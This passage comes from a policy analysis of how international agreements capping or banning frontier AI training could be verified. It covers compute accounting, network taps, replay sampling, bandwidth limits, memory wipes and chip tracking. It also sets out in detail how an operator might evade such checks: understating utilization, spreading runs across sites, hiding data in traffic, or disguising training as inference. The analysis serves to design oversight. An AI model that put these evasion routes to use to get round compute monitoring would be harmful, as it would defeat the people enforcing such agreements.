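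The operator then lists the jobs that the chips ran, including training, inference and work that has nothing to do with AI. For each large job it declares the model, the data, the code and how fully the job used the chips. Inspectors subtract the declared work from the measured work:

unexplained compute = sum over all chips (peak speed × utilization × time) − sum of operations in the declared jobs

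Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. Anyone who knows the size of the model and its training data can calculate the number of operations in a training job without readings from the chips. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data.

Suppose a lab declares that it trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That run would take 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On 32,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak, it should have lasted about 49 days. If the meters show that the chips ran at that rate for 90 days, the lab has to explain another 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

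The gap may have an innocent explanation. Training programs often repeat part of a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory, and this can add up to a third to the operations the chips perform. In the example, such repetition would explain at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the gap and leave 2.8 × 10^25 unexplained. Chips also break down during long runs, and the lab then has to redo the work done since it last saved the model. Inspectors have to judge how much of the gap these causes can explain, and the operator knows far more about them.

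When a gap remains, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for clarification before opening a focused investigation. Stronger measures include more intrusive checks at the site, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

### How closely the books have to balance

One million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If inspectors can account for only 99 percent of this, the remaining 1.3 × 10^26 or so FLOP is enough for a training run well above the EU's threshold and slightly above California's. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for about 99.99 percent.

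| Smallest hidden run that inspectors must rule out | Share of a year's work by one million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.8% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.08% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.008% |

In a country with ten million chips, each share would be ten times smaller.

Utilization is probably the weakest number in the calculation. If an operator's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak and it convinces inspectors that they ran at 38, it has hidden a twentieth of the year's computation. That is 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest training runs of late 2025 used. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem.

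Independent errors at different sites partly cancel when the sites are added up. If a thousand equal sites each had an independent error of 1 percent, the national total would be off by only about 0.03 percent (1 percent divided by the square root of 1,000). But if an operator understates utilization at every site, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel.

Reconciling compute accounts site by site helps more than doing so nationally. The roughly 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP are 3 percent of the capacity of a building with 10,000 chips, but only 0.03 percent of a national stock of one million. The violator could respond by taking three or four chips from each of a hundred such buildings, which would put each site's accounts off by only 0.03 percent. How much less efficient this would make the run is uncertain. *Verification for International AI Governance*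 (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread large runs over many sites with little loss.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP and above. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise. Compute accounting is therefore a plausible way to enforce a cap near the frontier, but it is too coarse to enforce a ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP by itself.

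A lab can exceed even a high cap by a small amount. If it declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^26, it needs to hide only slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to exceed the cap, or about 0.08 percent of the year's work in the example. The parties would have to decide whether such an excess matters. If they only worry about runs of twice the cap, they can tolerate a discrepancy of up to 0.8 percent in the records.

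The threshold for each check should still leave a margin, because a violator could split unreported work between a declared data center and a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the amount of unreported work that concerns the parties.

### Six sources of evidence

Even if the totals match, an operator may have mislabeled a job. Inspectors also have to confirm that declared work took place as described and followed the rules, and to look for undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle support all of these checks.

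| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of each chip's work, signed by the chip | Requires trust in chip suppliers; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared work | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
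| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between the accounts of different employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and other secret evidence | Hard for other countries to confirm |

Baker and colleagues estimate a regime's chance of detecting a violation by its weakest check, because a violator will choose the check that is easiest to defeat. Excellent records of declared training therefore add little if inspectors have no good way to notice unreported jobs on the same chips.

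Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Many people work on a large training run, which improves the chance that one of them will report it. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that a treaty regulating work in data centers would not be verifiable if it took effect today but would be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers and a separate data center, verified by both sides, where computers could test confidential material without revealing it.

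The five-year figure is a judgment, since nobody has tried such a system at scale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that states could use to check each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Checking what a declared run contained

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run from its records. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings of the training program and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The chips would periodically log a short fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check that each fingerprint belonged to a declared transcript. Inspectors could also load one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy.

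Shavit's plan needs chips that keep accurate logs. More recent designs record with devices outside the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. If the wire is an optical fiber, a passive splitter can divert part of the light to a recording device, so the device can copy the traffic without relaying it.

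The device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Nobody can work out the data from the hash. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data, so the operator is committed to a record it has not disclosed. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes and demand the matching data. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks them for compliance. If the data do not match the hash, the operator has lost or changed the record.

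Under the plan in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the secure facility gives inspectors only a result in an agreed format. The design does not require any digital device that both sides trust. Each side checks the other's results by repeating the calculations, and both can inspect the simple optical parts.

Even with a tap in place, an operator could run a secret job and hide the results in the timing of its traffic or in unused parts of the network headers, where a later check of the data would miss them. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add a gateway that erases such signals. They have specified its design and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

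The secure facility can also replay a job. It runs the declared program on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output. Inspectors need to replay only a sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and they replay k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95 percent chance of catching a disguised run, inspectors need to replay about 3/f records, where f is the fraction of records that belong to the run. Suppose one million chips produce a year of records, each covering the same amount of compute, and the operator has disguised a run of 10^26 FLOP as other work. Inspectors would need about 380 replays. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would need about 38,000.

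Replay could therefore reveal violations far too small to show up in the totals. The calculation assumes that the violator's work appears in the records and that a replay always exposes it, but neither is certain. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay is an unsolved problem.

A replay can also fail when the developer has been honest. AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different results. Inspectors can accept small differences, which a cheater could exploit, or require software that always calculates in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reportedly loses about 5 percent of its speed with such software.

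Training is harder to replay than inference. A model's answer to a user can be reproduced in seconds, but a training run takes months. A network tap at the edge of the data center would record only the data going in and the finished weights coming out, so inspectors would have to replay the whole run to check it. To check shorter segments, they would need copies of the model saved inside the data center during training, as Shavit proposed. By one estimate, each copy of a very large current model takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, because it includes the weights and other numbers needed for training.

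Network taps between the racks inside a data center would give a more detailed record. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can be simple enough for people to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and a separate cluster does the compliance checks.

### What engineers have built

By late 2026, engineers had built and tested several parts of such a system, but nobody had shown a complete one working against an operator trying to cheat. The organizations Ulyssean and Amodo have made prototype network taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026).

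Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes bench tests of the recording step, in which engineers tried to hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. An ordinary server with 32 processor cores kept up with packets of about 4,000 bytes or more, which modern AI data centers commonly use. At 1,500 bytes, the fastest method needed 48 of the server's 64 threads.

A full link carrying only 64-byte packets, the smallest size, would carry about 595 million packets per second, and no method kept up. A dishonest operator could exploit this by flooding the recorder with small packets, unless the rules treated lost records as a violation. The server approach would also require a bulky machine on every link. Links in the newest data centers run at two to four times the speed that Amodo Design tested.

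Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two larger projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A startup, Lucid Computing, operates racks of H100 servers as a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These descriptions come from the companies themselves. The Lucid test site still offers the more valuable kind of evidence, because most published figures come from cooperating operators.

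Software can recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their training as something else.

The UK AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The tests used confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they keep secret from each other. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break current versions of this feature.

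A complete data center with all these measures is still a proposal. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry build one, along with shared test sites for the hardware.

### Which jobs make up one run

Even with perfect records, inspectors who enforce a cap have to decide which jobs to add together. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a lab could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and begin a "new" run from the saved weights a month later. It could also hand the weights to another company for further training, or train several copies on different data and average them. Each job would stay below the cap, but the total training behind the final model would exceed it.

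Drafters could prevent most of this by defining a model's total as the operations spent on it directly plus those spent on every earlier model whose weights went into it, counting each earlier model only once. The hashes would help inspectors apply this rule by letting them compare the weights at the start of a run with the weights saved at the end of earlier runs. When a model is trained from scratch, inspectors could require the operator to generate the random starting weights by an agreed method, so that it could not pass off trained weights as a fresh start.

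Existing laws differ on what counts toward a model's training compute. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to improve a model's abilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. California's law counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a different official total under each law.

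The difference can be large. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Suppose a lab has lawfully trained a "teacher" model of one trillion parameters with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher generates 30 trillion tokens, and the lab uses them to train a "student" model of 300 billion parameters.

| What inspectors count | Total for the student | Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP |
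|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | About half the cap |
| Also the writing of the data | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Slightly over |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Twice the cap |

If only the student model's training counted, labs would have an incentive to move work into data production. Counting the teacher's training would catch distillation, but it would be hard to apply in general because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models. A lab that collected web pages would have to count the training compute of every model that wrote some of them. A workable rule might count only data that a lab ordered for training, above some minimum quantity. Even that would be difficult to check when the lab buys the data, because the teacher's owner would do the work in another data center and record it as ordinary service to a customer.

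Reinforcement learning raises the same problem within a single lab. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is technically inference, and it can take much of the compute. If the cap covered only adjusting the weights, the lab could produce the attempts in another building and declare them as inference. Inspectors would have to identify the kind of work and also trace where its outputs went.

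Modifications by other companies also need a rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold may be reasonable for deciding who has to file documents, but it would leave a large gap in a cap. Three companies could each add 30 percent of the original compute in turn, and the final model would have received nearly twice as much as the original.

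### Capping each run or a country's total

A cap on all the training a country does in a year would avoid most disputes about ancestry. It would not matter whether two jobs belonged to the same model, or whether one lab or several did the work, as long as all of it counted towards the total. The accounting could also be less exact. With a 1 percent error in the national total, a country may have exceeded its allowance by about 1 percent, which few governments would consider dangerous. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP on each run, an error of the same size could hide an entire run larger than the cap.

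A cap on a country's total training compute does not limit how much of that compute goes into its most capable model. If a country with one million H100-equivalents were allowed to use half its capacity for training, it would have about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. It could use all of this on one run more than ten times the size of the largest in late 2025. A cap on each run would prevent that, but at 10^26 FLOP per run the country could still train about 60 models a year, and its labs would learn a great deal from them.

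If a country had both a per-run limit and an annual national limit, mistakes about whether one training run continues another would do less harm. Suppose the country may use 10^26 FLOP in any one training run and 10^27 FLOP for all training in a year. A lab that passed off connected jobs as separate runs could exceed the per-run limit, but it could not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP in one year without also breaking the national limit. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, because both limits cover only training.

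A national total also requires a rule for rented chips. If training counts toward the total of the country where the chips are located, inspectors can use each site's records, but a lab can rent chips in a country with unused allowance. Counting the training toward the lab's home country prevents this, but cloud companies would then have to identify their customers and the customers' real owners, and report the compute to an office that adds up the figures across borders.

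Governments would also have to agree on the size of each country's allowance. Allowances proportional to current capacity would preserve the American lead, while equal allowances would force the United States to withdraw a much larger share of its chips from training.

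## Checking a ban while ordinary AI services keep running

Under a monopoly, no state has an allowance for frontier training, so inspectors don't have to check totals against a limit. How hard the ban is to check depends on what states may still do with the AI chips they own.

### Shutting the chips down

The simplest ban forbids any use of AI chips. Each state destroys its chips, hands them to the international body or keeps them switched off under guard. Inspectors at a declared site then check whether the chips are there and whether they have power. The inspectors don't need to know what the chips were computing, and no company has to show them its code.

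The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not go this far, but it contains the two procedures that such a ban would need, consolidation and verified shutdown. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. It must also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an operator cannot write off working chips as scrap and run them elsewhere.

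Consolidating chips could leave large data centers where they are, in private ownership. Small clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A coexistence regime could also consolidate chips, as Plan A does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side's auditors may enter the other's licensed data centers.

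The draft treaty's fallback is verified shutdown. If the technical body decides its methods cannot show that some hardware is free of prohibited work, the operator must switch that hardware off, and inspectors or other approved methods continuously confirm that it stays off. Scher and colleagues see a choice between permanent on-site inspectors and shutdown until better tools exist, because they expect that owners could get around today's remote monitoring.

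A shutdown makes power readings much more useful. In a working data center with 10,000 chips, the roughly 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP account for 3 percent of the load, which inspectors would have to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In a building that is supposed to be off, the same chips would stand out against a reading near zero. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors with physical access could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

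The ban's main drawback is the loss of AI services. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, current hardware running DeepSeek-R1 can produce up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, a million chips would produce ten billion tokens a second, more than one for every person alive, and a shutdown would end whatever people were using the chips for. The chips would be worth about $31 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

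Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips but decided against it because they believe inspectors can monitor working chips well enough. Destruction would give other states more time to respond if a government expelled the inspectors. That government could switch existing chips back on the same day, but rebuilding might take a decade or more if states had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them.

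A state would find it harder to take back chips that the international body held abroad than chips in a locked building on its own territory. The body could also use the chips to sell AI services to the states that gave them up, which would restore much of the civilian use. Hospitals and ministries would then send their requests to machines outside their government's control, and armed forces would probably refuse to send theirs.

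### Why the same chips can train

Most governments would presumably prefer a ban that lets them keep using their data centers for inference. Inspectors would then have to confirm that chips in constant use are not training a forbidden model.

Training and inference use very similar arithmetic. To answer a question (inference), a chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer. Training begins with the same calculation. The chip then works backward through the layers to find how each weight should change (the gradient) and adjusts the weights. The backward step is also mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at inference is usually good at training.

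MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart suggests designing a new kind of chip that cannot train AI models. Existing inference chips would probably be inefficient at pre-training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway.

On ordinary chips, the clearest difference between training and inference is how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different data. After each step, they must combine their gradients to keep the copies identical. Groups that serve users can work independently. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each group exchanges about 10^11 bytes per second with the others during training and about 10^6 during inference.

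Power readings are a weaker guide. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings would reliably distinguish training from inference if a state tried to disguise one as the other. In an informal test in 2026, an AI model programmed a chip to successfully train a small neural network while the chip's power draw traced the outline of a reclining man.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts is ordinary inference. If a run uses 10^25 FLOP and 90 percent of that goes into generating attempts, only 10^24 FLOP looks like training. If the developer adjusted the weights at a hidden site, inspectors could correctly report that a declared data center ran only inference, even though it had done 90 percent of the computation for a forbidden model.

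The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but to apply it, inspectors would have to know where the outputs went and which weights produced them.

A ban makes the second of these easier to establish than a cap does, because national labs under a cap produce new weights all the time. Under a monopoly, national data centers would run models that existed before the treaty and any that the international lab released. Inspectors could keep a list of approved weights, and an unlisted model running in a data center would be evidence of a breach. Baker and colleagues mention a similar check, confirming that every model in large-scale use has a declared training history. A strict check on new weights would also interrupt reinforcement learning, which normally alternates between generating attempts and updating the model.

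The list would be more complicated in practice because the draft treaty still permits smaller training runs. States would probably need separate buildings for those runs, so that inspectors could treat the other buildings as inference only.

Inference can be dangerous too, for example if a model carries out forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that monitoring inference would get harder the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty took effect.

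### Limiting the links between racks

A data center's chips sit in racks, cabinets that typically hold dozens of chips with very fast connections among them. Two networks connect the racks. The back-end network carries gradients during training, and the front-end network carries users' requests and the model's answers. Plan A proposes to remove the back-end network.

An outside assessor reviewed Plan A's methods in 2026, in what the assessor described as non-expert notes, and thought this would not be enough. By rough estimates from a chatbot, the front-end network can carry about 1 terabyte per second for each rack and the back-end network about 4, so gradients could travel over the front-end network instead. The assessor would therefore also limit front-end traffic to about 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) per rack. A rack that serves text needs only a few MB/s, again by a chatbot's estimate.

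The time needed to send an update is its size divided by the speed of the link. For a model with a trillion parameters and one byte for each, that gives:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

Without the limit, the same update would take seconds. Ordinary training needs many thousands of updates.

Scher and Thiergart described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which 128 chips have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. They thought engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see any code. The draft treaty lets its technical body impose such limits.

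Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea of limiting bandwidth between machines in July 2026, using two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training two language models produced between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second of traffic between the machines, averaged over time. Text inference produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second and short videos needed less, although they had worried that both might need too much bandwidth. A limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore allowed all three services and would have made ordinary training far too slow.

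They also tried DiLoCo, a published method in which machines train separately and combine their results only occasionally. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But the exchanges still reached 150 to 200 MB/s, and the monitor detected them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested their method on only four chips and small models, though it is meant for whole data centers. Their monitor ran as software on the machines under inspection, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings. A treaty would need limiters that inspectors could check physically. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a separate prototype that limits traffic through programmable network cards.

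The software version takes a few weeks of engineering work and no new hardware. However, loading a trillion-parameter model onto the chips at 10 MB/s would take more than a day. One solution is a separate server that the inspectors trust, which checks the weights against the approved list and then loads them at full speed.

Estimates of how much the limits would slow a determined violator differ widely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what reasonable limits would achieve. The assessor applied the compression reported for one 72-billion-parameter model to a trillion-parameter model and got a slowdown of only about 10-fold, because a rack would compute for 5 minutes and then spend about 50 minutes sending the result. The developers of the smaller model used 20 copies, while a frontier run would need thousands, so nobody knows whether the compression method would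 work at that scale.

The assessor aimed for a 1,000-fold slowdown. Plan A's optimistic estimate is that about 0.1 percent of the world's compute would escape monitoring. Once training on monitored chips is 1,000 times slower, a violator gains about as much from the hidden chips as from the monitored ones, so slowing the monitored ones further brings little benefit. If the assessor's 10-fold figure is right, link limits alone would achieve only a hundredth of that target.

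In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company Lucid Computing proposes adding a router that sends each user's request to a randomly chosen group of chips. This makes it harder for separate groups to cooperate on one training run, since an operator cannot choose which group receives a message. The design doesn't require anyone to read the traffic or repeat the calculations.

A link limit has no effect on training inside a single group, because that training sends nothing over the restricted links. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 225 days and 10^26 in about 62 years. The method is therefore much better suited to a ban line of 10^26 than to the draft treaty's 10^24. Smaller groups would slow this training, but large models need dozens of chips with fast links just to answer questions.

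### Wiping the memory

Regular memory wipes would make link limits more effective. A rack that is secretly training has to store its progress between exchanges. If inspectors have the operator erase the rack's memory before that progress can be sent over the slow link, the work is lost.

Inspectors cannot rely on the operator's claim that the memory is empty, so they have the machine fill it with numbers. They send a short starting value, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to occupy all its storage. They then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which left no room for anything else. All connected machines must do this at once, or the operator could move data from one to another. Afterwards the operator reloads an approved model.

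Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests. The engineers ran the complete erasure on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. On a server with Nvidia H200 chips, they measured how fast they could fill the memory. Scaling up from that speed, they estimate that one tray of a rack with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

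The disks take far longer. A test drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged about 160 MB/s once its fast section was full, and writing 1 terabyte took about 95 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space would need about 24 hours. This figure is extrapolated from a single drive, although the assessor of Plan A cited it as the result of an initial test. Amodo Design expects that writing to several drives at once could shorten the time.

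Estimates of how much memory a wipe would miss also differ. Amodo Design believes it can reduce the unwiped memory to less than about 1 gigabyte. The assessor read the company's figures as leaving more than 100 terabytes across a rack, mostly reserve drive space that the computer cannot normally reach. Someone who worked on Plan A replied that the disks could stay outside the racks, which would remove both the delay and most of the unwiped memory. Amodo Design plans to study data centers built that way.

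Wiping also takes the chips out of service. The table shows how much data a rack could send at 10 MB/s between wipes if operators accept losing 10 percent of chip time to wiping. A full update of the trillion-parameter model is 1,000 gigabytes.

| Time for one wipe | Wipes start every | Data a rack can send in between |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 days | 7,800 gigabytes |
| 43 minutes | 7 hours | 230 gigabytes |
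| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 2.7 gigabytes |

If the rack is wiped every 24 hours, it could send nearly eight full updates between wipes. If it is wiped every 43 minutes, it could send only about a quarter of one, which is a significant obstacle, but compressed updates could still fit. Only the interval in the last row would come close to stopping the exchange, and nobody has wiped a rack in 30 seconds.

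*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a similar standard. Its author would be confident that inference checks slow training substantially only if operators could wipe memory every few minutes, prove what more than 95 percent of the computation was for, or have enough outputs recalculated that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that could do any of these.

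### Bounding each task

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose limits on individual tasks. An operator's work is "compartmentalized" if it divides into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and little compute. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to get around the test.

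The argument depends on how little a task needs besides the model. The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and a fixed program. Anyone who has both can reproduce an answer from the user's text alone, and even a million tokens of text take up only about 2 megabytes. Running a trillion-parameter model on that much text takes roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 500,000 of a 10^24 FLOP run.

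Training does not fit within such limits. Reproducing a finished model from the original weights requires all the training data and compute, so it cannot count as one small task. If the operator divides the run into many short steps, each step needs the state from the previous one. For a very large model, that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the million-token text. A violator could shrink the state, but would have to do so by an enormous factor to stay within the limits.

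To check the limits, inspectors could record traffic with network taps and have a sample of tasks replayed on the operator's machines. They would see only hashes of the data, the size of each input and output, and the compute used, not the weights, the code or the users' requests. This is less intrusive than replaying tasks on the inspectors' own hardware. The assessor thought both sides would still have to trust the device that makes the hashes.

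So far the evidence is a theoretical argument. The assessor found it promising but had not worked out whether it succeeds, and had no estimate of how much the scheme would slow inference. The Plan A contributor asked how inspectors would confirm that the fixed weights were approved ones. This matters most for reinforcement learning, because every attempt at a problem is a small task that looks legitimate, and the violation only becomes visible when the operator replaces the weights. Bounded tasks would therefore also need strict control over model loading, possibly with wipes and link limits.

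### Proving the work without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. The operator of an inference-only data center would publish a hash of an approved model's weights. Inspectors could then pick any answer, and the operator would prove that this model had produced it from the recorded request. Inspectors would need network taps to record the traffic, and the operator would have to set aside some chips to produce the proofs.

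The usual objection is cost. In the assessor's own experiments, with very small models, proving that one token was genuine took over a million times as long as producing it. The assessor argued that this is affordable because inspectors need proofs for only a few tokens, chosen after the answers have gone out:

share of tokens proved = share of compute set aside ÷ cost factor = 0.001 ÷ 10^6 = 10^-9

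By this estimate, a data center that reserves 0.1 percent of its compute can prove one token in a billion. A cheating operator could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before inspectors caught one.

The assessor first estimated the data hidden in a billion false tokens at a few gigabytes. The estimate later rose to tens of terabytes, because each step of inference also produces internal data, about 30 kilobytes for a large current model. Tens of terabytes is enough for tens of full updates to a trillion-parameter model. That is still far less than ordinary training needs, but much less reassuring than the first estimate.

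Specialists also told the Plan A contributor that an operator would have to produce a proof for every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 tokens of context, proofs would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The assessor replied that hashes of the stored intermediate results should make this unnecessary, and the two had not settled the point. Proof systems can also contain mistakes that let a false statement pass, and small rounding differences between chips may cause trouble for honest operators.

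In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) challenge the view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical at frontier scale. Earlier systems covered only inference or light adjustments to a model and reached about 13 billion parameters. They propose proofs about training itself, including how much compute a run used. If the proposal works, it would mainly help verify a cap, because a lab would have a declared run to prove things about, whereas under a ban the operator claims that there was no run.

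*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists replay in an isolated facility as the first choice. It includes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature, and memory wipes as a supporting measure.

### Which ban is easier to check than a cap

At declared sites, a ban that shuts the chips down is easier to check than any cap. With existing equipment, inspectors can count the chips and confirm that they have no power. This avoids disputes about how efficiently a job ran or which jobs belong to one model.

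A ban that permits inference lets inspectors use some measures they could not use under a cap. They can remove the back-end network, slow the remaining links, wipe memory and refuse unfamiliar weights. At a national lab that is allowed to train frontier models, any of these measures would stop or badly disrupt lawful work.

But the violations inspectors are looking for are also much smaller. Suppose a state secretly devotes a year's work by one million H100-equivalents, about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, to one training run, and the inspectors' measures slow that run by a given factor.

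| Slowdown | Training compute after one year | Compared with a ban line of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,300 times higher |
| 100-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 130 times higher |
| 1,000-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 times higher |

This is an extreme case, since a state that stopped serving its users would attract attention. Even so, a 1,000-fold slowdown would keep the state well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not below 10^24. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to detect the training as well as slow it.

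National totals would not be precise enough to check a ban while ordinary AI services keep running, since an error of 5 percent could hide an entire frontier training run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* likewise predicts that figures such as the ratio of training to inference will not stop covert development, and calls for a record of each job.

Inspectors also have less information under a ban than under a cap. Under a cap, a lab training lawfully declares its run, and inspectors can compare the declaration with the chips' activity and replay parts of the run. An operator breaking a ban declares only inference, so inspectors have to search an enormous volume of real customer traffic for signs of training.

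A ban that permits inference is harder to check than a cap near the frontier if the ban line is as low as 10^24 FLOP. It might be easier to check if the line is around 10^26 FLOP, because link limits alone would prevent any single group of chips from reaching it. But the higher line would protect a monopoly less, since national labs could train much more capable models below it.

States could combine the two bans over time. They could begin with the chips switched off, then let data centers restart one at a time as inspectors showed on working racks that their methods could detect a disguised training run. Any site that passed would lose its AI services only temporarily, but operators would have a strong reason to press for approval before the methods were ready.

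## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

Network taps, link limits and memory wipes only work in buildings that inspectors know about. A state could follow every rule at its declared data centers and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Inspectors can look for undeclared sites by tracking AI chips from the factory to their final location, or by searching for the buildings that house them.

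Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as the training threshold falls. They classify two of the eight proposals they compare, the Pause Button and *Keep the Future Human*, as having no method for finding hidden chips.

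### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

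Inspectors could watch a small number of factories and follow each chip through manufacturing, testing and packaging until an operator installed it in a monitored data center. States would normally refuse to ship chips anywhere else, and a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

Suppliers' figures would provide a check on one another. If memory companies ship six million units and each chip needs six, packaging plants should produce about a million chips. If the plants report only 950,000, someone has to explain what happened to the other 300,000 units of memory.

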